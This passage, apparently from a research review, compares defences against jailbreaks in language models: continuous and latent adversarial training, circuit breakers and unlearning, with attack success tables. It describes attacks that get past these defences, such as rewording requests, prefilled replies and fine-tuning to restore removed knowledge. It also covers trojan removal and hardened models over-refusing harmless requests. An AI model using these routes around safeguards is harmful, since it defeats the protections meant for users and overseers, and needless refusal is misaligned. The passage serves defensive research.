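Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs 165.6 million passes, compared with 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold reduction, which matches CAPO; the reduction for CAT would be about 708-fold. Both figures assume that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would lower the reductions to about 75-fold and 177-fold. On one A100, a single update of Mistral's weights took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the new methods, although R2D2's batch was four times as large.

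### Results on small models

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 7 billion weights on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN, one of the attacks, evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, the share of 40 simple harmless requests that each model answered, and two measures of general ability.

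| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 38.9 | 5.76 |
| with CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 38.3 | 4.64 |
| with CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 | 37.5 | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 69.4 | 8.14 |
| with CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 67.3 | 7.39 |
| with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 67.2 | 7.53 |
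| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 54.3 | 6.74 |
| with CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 50.7 | 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 60.3 | 7.28 |
| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 56.7 | 5.51 |
| with R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 61.7 | 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 | 43.2 | 6.27 |
| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 43.0 | 6.04 |

The paper calls the hardened Zephyr model CAT in the text but CAPO in the results table, and it gives R2D2's rate under PAIR as 40% in one place and 60% in another.

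Training on shifted embeddings greatly reduced the success of GCG, which works with actual tokens. The method rests on the hope that a model that is safe in the region around each embedding will also be safe against many real prompts. Fu and Wang (2026) prove a result of this kind for a simplified model in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. CAT was less effective against PAIR, which still succeeded 77.5% of the time on Mistral and as often as before on Phi-3-mini. CAPO reduced the success rate of all three attacks to zero on Phi-3-mini, but another attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

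The training also made written answers somewhat worse. Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell by 1.77 points, about the difference between the original Zephyr and the much smaller Gemma. MMLU scores fell by less than four points for every model.

To check whether the attacks mattered, Xhonneux and colleagues also ran CAPO's preference training without them. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case, so the refusal examples alone gave no robustness. They also found that a single large search step worked about as well as ten small ones. GCG's success rate on Gemma fell by 62.5 points with one step and by 52.5 with ten, though the one-step model lost slightly more on the ability tests. If this holds for larger models, most of the search's remaining computation is avoidable.

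Raising $\varepsilon$, the limit on how far an attack can shift the embeddings, trains the model against stronger attacks, which makes it more robust but less capable. Lowering $\beta$ has the same effect. At one extreme, GCG could barely influence a Gemma model, but the model scored about zero on MMLU. At the other, the model scored about 39% and had practically no protection. The training covers only shifts within the limit, and embedding attacks with no limit broke every model the researchers trained, just as stronger embedding attacks broke circuit breakers.

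Later tests give a less favourable picture. While developing a variant of their own, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained CAT and CAPO from the public code. They also used 40 HarmBench requests and averaged the success rates of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG:

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO |
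|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6 | 7.5 | 22.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0 | 10.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.3 | 10.6 | 0 |

CAT was much better than CAPO on the two models with little safety training, but much worse on Llama 2. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time both before and after CAT, and 30% of the time against a released CAT model. The large improvement in the original paper (from 42.5% to 5%) therefore seems to depend on details of the training or the test. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded 5.0% of the time against the original model, 6.3% against the retrained CAT model and 1.3% against a released one.

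The method may also help less against other kinds of misuse. *SecPO* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time across six versions of training on shifted embeddings. They succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of written attacks, so the embedding search brought no benefit in this test.

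### When a test rewards the wrong thing

Xhonneux and colleagues found two faults in how researchers had been testing adversarially trained models. Both make a model look more useful than it is.

HarmBench's requests are mostly commands that begin with words like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". A model trained to refuse them can learn to refuse the style as well as the content. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when the request was a command but agreed when it was a polite question. It also refused a command to give bomb-making instructions but answered when the request was a polite question.

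The researchers wrote two small tests to measure this. One has 40 harmless commands in HarmBench's style, such as a request to explain how to bake a chocolate cake. These are the harmless requests in the results table, of which R2D2 answered only 42.5% and Phi-3-mini with CAT only 65%. The other test only rewords harmful requests politely. R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of these, Mistral with CAT to 15% and Zephyr with CAT to 0%. Gemma gave harmful answers to 10% with CAPO and 5% with no defence, a difference of two requests.

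The second fault concerns the chat format, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. Researchers usually run attacks with the chat format and MMLU without it, so the results don't show whether a model is both robust and capable in the same format. A model can refuse nearly everything in chat and still get a good MMLU score, because it doesn't behave like a chatbot outside the chat format.

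To see how much this mattered, Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions in the chat format. The original models refused none. R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, so CAT was only moderately better here. The other models trained with CAT refused between 5 and 20, and the two trained with CAPO refused 0 and 2. MT-Bench uses the chat format, but it can also fail to reveal the problem because its questions aren't in HarmBench's style.

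### Shifting activations against failures nobody has named

CAT and CAPO need a harmful answer for every request they train on, so the developer has to know what to prevent. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wanted a method for failures that the developer can't name. Latent adversarial training shifts the activations at a layer inside the model instead of the embeddings. If $\mathbf{h}_\theta(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $g_\theta$ stands for the layers after it, the problem becomes

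$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(\mathbf{h}_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

In this untargeted form, the search is meant to make the correct output $y_i$ less likely, not to produce any particular wrong one, so training needs only examples of good behaviour.

The argument for working inside the model is that later layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does. A failure may have a rare trigger that no tester would type, while the internal state behind it may be close to an ordinary one. The search can reach that state without finding the trigger, though it can also reach states that no real input produces. Casper and colleagues use shifts in the activations as a substitute for inputs that nobody has thought of, and don't expect attackers to have access to the activations themselves.

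They tested this with trojans, the hidden triggers of backdoor attacks. In each experiment they planted eight trojans, then trained the network further on clean data and checked whether the trojans survived. They compared latent shifts, ordinary adversarial training and random shifts in this further training. For images, they also tested 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Latent training gave the best combinations of accuracy and robustness throughout. By their measure of the overall trade-off, its improvement over ordinary adversarial training was 68% greater for the new attacks, 68% greater for trojans triggered by a small patch in the picture, and 1.5% greater for trojans triggered by natural features. Most versions of ordinary adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to the new attacks.

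The results for language were weaker. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training outperformed training with shifted embeddings by about 1% on both measures. The text generation experiments used Llama 2 7B and two datasets of good and bad replies. Latent training removed the trojans better than training with shifted embeddings on one dataset but worse on the other, although the trojans were the same. With some settings, all three kinds of training further entrenched the trojans.

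That last result is a serious problem for a method meant to address unknown failures, because a developer who doesn't know about a trojan can't check whether training has strengthened it. Casper and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the choice of layer, with no principled way to set the size of the shift. They did not test it against jailbreaks.

### Aiming the shifts at a known harm

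Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. For a harmful request with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$, it looks for the shift that minimises

$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{h}+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(y \mid \mathbf{h}+\delta)\big).$$

If the harmful answer has a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.7, the loss is $1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81$. A shift that changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.62. The search shifts activations only at the prompt tokens, at four layers spread through the model. The training program then updates the weights using the same loss with the two answers exchanged. A further loss on harmless conversations preserves the model's other behaviour.

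Sheshadri and colleagues compared plain refusal training on Llama 3 8B with refusal training that also shifted the model's embeddings and activations. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, as scored by the StrongREJECT judge.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Reply begun for the model | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
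| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

Refusal training accounted for much of the drop in success for most attacks, but it made PAIR more successful, and adding the shifts corrected that. With the shifts, MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. The judge may have wrongly counted some of the remaining attacks as successes. But Sheshadri and colleagues also got past the defence with a prompt they wrote themselves, which presented a harmful request as a history question for school.

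On Llama 2 7B, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. GPU hours fell only about 36-fold, so comparing the number of passes can greatly overstate how much GPU time a method saves in practice.

On Llama 3 8B, untargeted shifts worked about as well as targeted ones against some attacks, but much worse against GCG and attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the reply. A developer who can supply examples of the harm therefore gets better protection by using them, although untargeted shifts reduced general ability less.

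The second experiment again tested trojans, using five models in which other researchers had planted a secret trigger for harmful replies. Sheshadri and colleagues trained them without the triggers, using only general examples of harmful text. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. With the trigger present, one of the five models scored −12.9 before training and −8.7 after ordinary preference training. Adding targeted shifts raised the score to 2.7. All five models improved greatly, with less than one percentage point of additional loss on MMLU. These results are more consistent than those of the untargeted method, but the targeted method requires the developer to know roughly what the trojan does.

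The third experiment added targeted shifts to unlearning. While RMU scrambled the activations on dangerous text, the shifts were chosen to restore the model's ability to predict that text. Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell to 24.4%, compared with 28.4% for RMU alone, and its MMLU score fell by a further 1.2 points. The knowledge was still easy to recover. Brief retraining on two examples raised biology accuracy to 50.3% with RMU alone and 43.0% with RMU and shifts. Without the shifts, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model, averaged over both subjects and two unlearning methods. With them, it closed 59.9%. Practising against shifted activations therefore gives only limited protection against someone who can change the weights.

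Continuous adversarial training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 99.8% compliance with harmless requests on Llama 3 8B. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on harder prompts, using the hard part of OR-Bench. The model refused 53% of these harmless prompts before targeted latent training and 99% afterwards. Keeping its general abilities took 165,297 harmless training examples, in addition to 4,947 harmful ones.

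Merzouk and colleagues' version uses no harmful examples. It trains the model to disagree with 66 statements from personality tests, such as "I insult people", while the embedding-space attack pushes it to agree. Attack success on HarmBench fell to nearly zero, and the model refused 66% of the OR-Bench prompts. The personality traits may not fully explain the drop in attack success, because training with shuffled answers or with statements unrelated to safety could also lower it, though this severely reduced the model's general ability. The researchers did not design an attack around the personality statements.

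## How far continuous adversarial training carries over to ordinary language

Continuous adversarial training trains a model on shifted embeddings that no typed text can produce. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), a study of models that learn one task after another, reports that replacing each shifted embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary recovered the original text every time. Training against such shifts still makes models harder to attack with typed prompts, as the results for GCG showed.

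CAT protects against some attacks much better than others. *MixAT* (2025) reports that CAT cut the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 47.5% to 7.5% for GCG and from 82.5% to 5% for human-written jailbreaks, while PAIR's rate went from 67.5% to 70%. GCG adds a string of tokens to the request, and the human-written jailbreaks place the request inside a ready-made text, so both keep its wording. PAIR rewrites the request. CAT seems to protect against requests phrased like its training examples, whatever text surrounds them, but much less against requests phrased in other ways.

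In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), shifting instruction embeddings during training made models that work with images more robust to reworded instructions. The tasks were ordinary and did not involve an attacker trying to get around a refusal.

### A proof in a simplified model

Fu and Wang explain the transfer from embeddings to typed prompts with a theory of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Their prompts contain $N$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, followed by a new input. Each answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in its input, and the weights differ from prompt to prompt. For example, given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the new input 4, the model should answer 12.

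The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps. An embedding matrix $W$ first turns each $x_i$ into $Wx_i$. During training, a search can shift every embedded example by up to $\varepsilon$ to make the answer as wrong as possible. In the test, the attacker changes the last $M$ inputs before they are embedded, each by up to $\rho$, to imitate attacks that add text to the end of a prompt.

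Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected error under this attack is at most

$$O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and $O$ hides constant factors. Suppose that $N = 20$, $M = 10$ and $\rho = 4$, and that $W$ has two singular values, both 1. The fraction is then 2.8 without shifts, 2.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 1.4 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.16 at $\varepsilon = 2$. For a given embedding matrix, a larger radius lowers the bound, but a radius well below the smallest singular value hardly changes it.

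In this model, adversarial training in embedding space should help because an attacker who changes an input by $\delta$ shifts its embedding by $W\delta$, and training included shifts of this kind.

The inputs in this simplified theory are lists of numbers that an attacker can change by any amount, so it includes neither a vocabulary nor an equivalent of paraphrasing. The attacker in the theory wants the model to output a wrong number, whereas someone attacking a chatbot wants a particular harmful answer. The proof also applies to a model that minimises an upper bound on the training loss instead of the loss itself.

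The bound is also a poor measure of usefulness. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model implies that, with $W$ held fixed, the model's answers shrink towards zero as $\varepsilon$ grows, whatever the examples in the prompt. Such a model is robust because it ignores its input, much like a chatbot that refuses everything, and the $O(1)$ term absorbs the resulting error.

### The regulariser and its tests

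Very large singular values raise the numerator of the bound, and a very small one lowers the denominator. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the CAT loss for singular values that lie far from their average $\bar\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2.$$

Singular values of 1, 2 and 6 give a sum of 14, while 2, 3 and 4 give a sum of 2.

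They compared ER-CAT with CAT on six models, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts with each jailbreak prompt. The table gives attack success rates for two of the six attacks. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
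|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

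Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness, though no model improved on both. On Vicuna and Mistral, the answers improved but both attacks succeeded more often. On the other four models, both attacks succeeded less often but the answers got worse, much worse on Llama-3.1.

CAT and ER-CAT also differ in the weight given to the attack part of the loss, which was 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. That difference alone could explain the better answers on Vicuna and Mistral. When Fu and Wang varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 on two models, they found no clear trend, and they suspect that the optimiser cancels much of its effect. These tests are weak evidence for the regulariser and the theory behind it.

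PAIR had a low attack success rate against Mistral after continuous adversarial training (CAT), but the model's answers also became much worse. Its win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%.

### Two sources of error

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain the missed rewordings as a problem of training data. A developer would like to minimise the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that might draw out a harmful answer:

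$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)\right],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of real prompts $x$ and harmful answers $y$. In practice, training averages over a fixed list of examples.

Continuous adversarial training can fail because the search misses the worst shift near a training example (a search error) or because the training set lacks some kinds of prompt (a coverage error). A model trained thoroughly on shifts around a harmful request in the present tense can still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Hu and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on search errors and neglected coverage errors, and that simple rewordings exploit this gap.

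Searching harder near the same examples can reduce a model's general ability. In one set-up in *SecPO*, the prompt injection study, doubling the search from five steps to ten lowered attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 45.2% to 25.9%.

Two variants from 2026 also keep the same kind of examples. In one, Zhang and colleagues weight the average training loss toward the examples the model handles worst. On Mistral-7B, this lowered CAT's average attack success rate from 10.0% to 5.6%. They acknowledge that this weighting doesn't guarantee protection against substantially different attacks.

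The other variant reduces the computation needed for training. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) freeze the model and train only a small low-rank correction to its activations. They also run the search on a slimmed-down copy of the model. This took 29.6% less computation per step on average than latent adversarial training, with some loss of robustness. They tested the method on classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, so it isn't known how well it would protect a chatbot.

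### Starting the search from a paraphrase

MixAT tackles coverage by moving the starting point. For about half the training batches, it replaces the harmful requests with paraphrases that draw on 40 strategies of persuasion, then searches for the worst shift around each paraphrase. The allowed inputs are

$$\{x'+\delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of the request $x$. A small shift can't turn one sentence into another, but a new starting point can be as far from the original request as the paraphrase takes it.

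*MixAT* mainly measures the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. On Llama 3 8B, this was 82.5% with CAT and 25% with MixAT. Training on paraphrases and shifts in separate examples left it at 37.5%, so combining them in the same example helped. However, the MixAT model complied with only 40% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 98% before training and 48.4% with CAT.

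### Distributional Adversarial Training

MixAT still depends on a predefined list of paraphrasing strategies. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), by Hu and colleagues, aims to draw training prompts from closer to the full range of language. It uses a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model can therefore generate prompts that are likely to precede it.

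The diffusion model LLaDA-8B generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours in HarmBench's training set. These were tried on the model to be hardened, the StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and the best 16 prompts per behaviour were kept. The model then underwent continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts.

For this last stage, Hu and colleagues changed the original CAT by removing the cut-offs on the loss and setting the limit on shifts so high that only the number of search steps restricts the attack. They made the same changes to the CAT model in their comparison.

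Prompts generated this way were more varied than GCG's and worked on other models more often. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that these prompts exploit patterns common to the text most models learn from, whereas GCG exploits quirks of one model.

### The bound and its assumption

Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average worst-case loss when the diffusion model supplies the prompts. Hu and colleagues prove that

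$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The loss must lie between $-M$ and $M$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a harmful answer, averaged over harmful answers, and is unrelated to the size of a shift. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts, and ranges from 0 to 1.

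Suppose a harmful answer has only two possible prompts. Real users write them 70% and 30% of the time, and the diffusion model generates them 60% and 40% of the time, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the losses are 5 and −5, then $M = 5$. The average loss is $0.7\times5 - 0.3\times5 = 2$ on real prompts and $0.6\times5 - 0.4\times5 = 1$ on generated ones. The difference of 1 equals $2M\varepsilon = 2\times5\times0.1$.

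If a quantity lies between $-M$ and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between the distributions. Applying this bound to each harmful answer and then averaging over the answers proves the result.

The difficulty lies in assuming that $\varepsilon$ is small. If a fifth of the real prompts for an answer are in languages that the diffusion model never produces, the distance for that answer is at least 0.2, however well the model covers the rest. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because the real distribution of prompts is unknown. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is $2M$, which is already the largest possible difference between two averages that lie between $-M$ and $M$.

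The experiments also depart from the theorem. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes the distribution the prompts come from. Hu and colleagues point out that clipping the loss would guarantee a value for $M$, but they trained without clipping because this improved robustness. Both quantities in the theorem are also averages, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The theorem therefore gives a reason to want better coverage, but its guarantee does not extend to the trained models.

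### What DAT achieved

The tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. The attacks included GCG, PAIR, randomly scrambled text, plain requests repeated 1,000 times, and about 1,000 prompts from a diffusion model. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts produced a harmful reply. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column gives the percentage of requests for which at least one attack worked. The MixAT versions tested were also trained on some GCG prompts.

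| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled text | Repeated requests | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| with CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| with latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| with circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| with MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| with diffusion prompts, no shifts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
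| with DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 |
| with CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| with MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| with DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

DAT has by far the lowest rates in the last column, but nearly all of that advantage comes from the diffusion prompts. On the other four attacks, MixAT did about as well or slightly better. The diffusion prompts resemble DAT's training data more than any other attack does, because the same technique produced both. The test requests came from a different collection than the training requests, so DAT had to generalise to some extent. A fairer test of coverage would still use rewordings from an unrelated source, and PAIR is the only attack in the table that does. The tests also leave out past-tense and translated requests, which Hu and colleagues use as examples when they introduce the problem.

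The diffusion prompts got past every one of the older defences at least 75% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT failed because it trains on attacks specific to one model, such as GCG. This can be only part of the reason, because GCG prompts made up just 10% of that version's training mix, while paraphrases made up 45%.

The next table shows the percentage of XSTest prompts each model complied with, and its percentage accuracy on MMLU and on two sets of school science questions from the ARC test.

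| Model and defence | XSTest | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 63.8 | 81.5 | 53.0 |
| with CAT | 46.4 | 63.7 | 81.0 | 52.0 |
| with latent adversarial training | 44.4 | 61.9 | 78.4 | 48.5 |
| with circuit breakers | 67.2 | 63.6 | 81.5 | 53.3 |
| with MixAT | 45.6 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 51.3 |
| with diffusion prompts, no shifts | 53.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| with DAT | 46.4 | 63.9 | 81.3 | 52.1 |
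| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.8 | 78.9 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| with CAT | 54.4 | 78.7 | 85.6 | 60.7 |
| with MixAT | 38.8 | 77.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| with DAT | 46.4 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 |

DAT's main drawback is over-refusal. Compliance on XSTest fell by about 20 points on Llama, as it did with CAT, and by 28 points on Qwen. Qwen also lost 4.6 points on the easy science questions. The circuit breaker model had trained on XSTest, so its high score there is little evidence that it avoids over-refusal. The undefended Llama scored 98% on XSTest in the MixAT tests and 66% in these tests, so the scores in the two papers aren't comparable.

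The version trained on diffusion prompts without shifts separates the two errors. Better examples alone cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 98% to 23%, but scrambled text still worked 88% of the time. Adding the shifts stopped the scrambled text completely, though the diffusion attack's success rate rose to 32%.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number and quality of the generated prompts on Llama. The diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time when they trained on one prompt per behaviour and 22% of the time when they trained on 16. When they used the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 best, at a similar level of compliance, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, which was more often than with one good prompt.

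*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside the model. Its method trains Llama 3 8B on simulated activations meant to resemble those that jailbreaks cause. When the simulation did not search for harmful activations, it covered little of the region that real jailbreaks reach, and robustness soon stopped improving. With an adversarial search, coverage rose quickly for every family of attacks tested, and robustness improved with it.

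## The three methods compared: assumed threats and results under shared tests

Continuous adversarial training leaves gaps that depend largely on which requests the developer thought to include. Unlearning and circuit breakers also start from a list the developer draws up before release, but the lists contain different things, so the gaps differ. The table uses RMU as its example of unlearning.

| | Unlearning | Circuit breakers | Continuous adversarial training |
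|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer lists | Dangerous topics, with sample texts | Harmful outputs, with sample answers | Harmful requests, and how far the search may shift them |
| What may then vary | The wording and purpose of a question on the topic | The prompt that leads to the answer | The embeddings or activations, within the limit |
| Access assumed | Prompts to a hosted model | Prompts, with control of embeddings and activations as a worst case | Prompts, with shifted embeddings or activations as practice |
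| Usual side effect | Worse answers on neighbouring harmless topics | Gibberish or refusals on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Refusals of harmless requests and weaker written answers |
| Typical failure | Brief fine-tuning restores the knowledge | A prompt leads to the answer through activations unlike those in training | A reworded request gets an answer |

A short list of topics can cover millions of possible questions, but it helps only where the harm depends on specialist knowledge. Writing a harassing message requires no such knowledge, so a developer who wants to prevent harassment has to train on harmful answers or harmful requests instead.

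None of the entries under "access assumed" includes retraining the model. The methods therefore have to be judged separately on how well they resist the attackers their designers had in mind and on how much protection remains once someone has the weights.

### One request under each method

As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous request, suppose a developer wants a model not to help anyone make sourdough bread, and a user asks, "How do I make a sourdough starter?"

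To use RMU, the developer collects articles about sourdough as the forget set. After training, when the model reads "sourdough starter", its activations turn into noise at an early layer, so the later layers receive no useful information. The reply is gibberish or a wrong guess, and the model would also fail a multiple-choice exam on wild yeast. Rewording the question shouldn't help the user much if it is still about sourdough. A question about brewing beer may also get a poor answer, because brewing and sourdough share much of their vocabulary.

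To train a model with circuit breakers, the developer collects sourdough recipes. The trained model may process a request for a recipe normally and even begin, "Mix equal weights of flour and water". Its activations then diverge from those that used to produce recipes, and the sentence becomes incoherent. This can happen even if the user has written the first words of the reply. The same model may still do well on a multiple-choice exam about yeast, because it only has to produce a letter.

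In continuous adversarial training, the developer pairs the request with a refusal and a recipe. At each training step, a search shifts the request's embeddings until the recipe becomes likely, and then a weight update makes the refusal more likely. The finished model still has the recipe in its weights but refuses from the first word. It should also refuse if the user adds a string of odd tokens to the question. But if the user asks how bakers raised their bread before shops sold yeast, the model may describe a starter in full, because none of the training requests looked like that.

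Someone who downloads the weights can ignore these differences and fine-tune the model on bread recipes.

### Attackers who can only type

Li and colleagues reported success rates above 70% for people attacking models in long conversations, but not against every defence. Against circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B, people succeeded on 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. Against latent adversarial training, the figures were 75.4% and 10.0%.

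Human testers also outperformed automated attacks against RMU. On 43 open questions about biosecurity, they recovered 11 more answers than the six automated attacks combined. They still succeeded less often against RMU than against any of the defences tested on HarmBench, although they had no fixed time limit. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, which Li and colleagues suspect held them back, so an expert might do better.

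The human and automated rates aren't directly comparable, as the paper warns. Comparing the human results across defences is less of a problem, though the people involved varied between defences and may have differed in skill.

In one such comparison, the ranking reverses between automated and human attacks. Every automated text attack on Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with other techniques, had a success rate of zero in its developers' own tests, lower than the 8.3% for circuit breakers alone. Human attackers succeeded 70.4% of the time against Cygnet and 51.7% of the time against plain circuit breakers.

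Strong protection had a drawback for users. One tester found these models all too safe and, as a user, would look for something else.

### How the ranking changes with access

Comparing unlearning with rerouting requires training both on the same material. Che and colleagues did this by applying eight methods to Llama 3 8B, with the same biology papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They used rerouting as an unlearning method, training on the biology papers instead of harmful answers. It therefore disrupted activations while the model was still processing a question, so the effect could be measured with a multiple-choice exam.

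They saved each model at eight points in training and picked the best one with an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(W - W') - (U - U')}{W - 0.25}.$$

$W$ and $W'$ are the model's accuracy on WMDP biology before and after unlearning, and 0.25 is the accuracy of blind guessing. $U$ and $U'$ measure general ability before and after. Each is a weighted average of scores on MMLU, AGIEval (another exam) and MT-Bench. MT-Bench counts for half because it is the only one of the three that tests writing. A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on the forgotten subject and has lost none of its general ability.

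Rerouting lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability from about 0.65 to 0.64, so its score is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96$, the highest of the eight. The table gives biology accuracy and MMLU in per cent for most of the methods. ELM trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains a model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it.

| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | Unlearning score |
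|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 0 |
| Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 0.17 |
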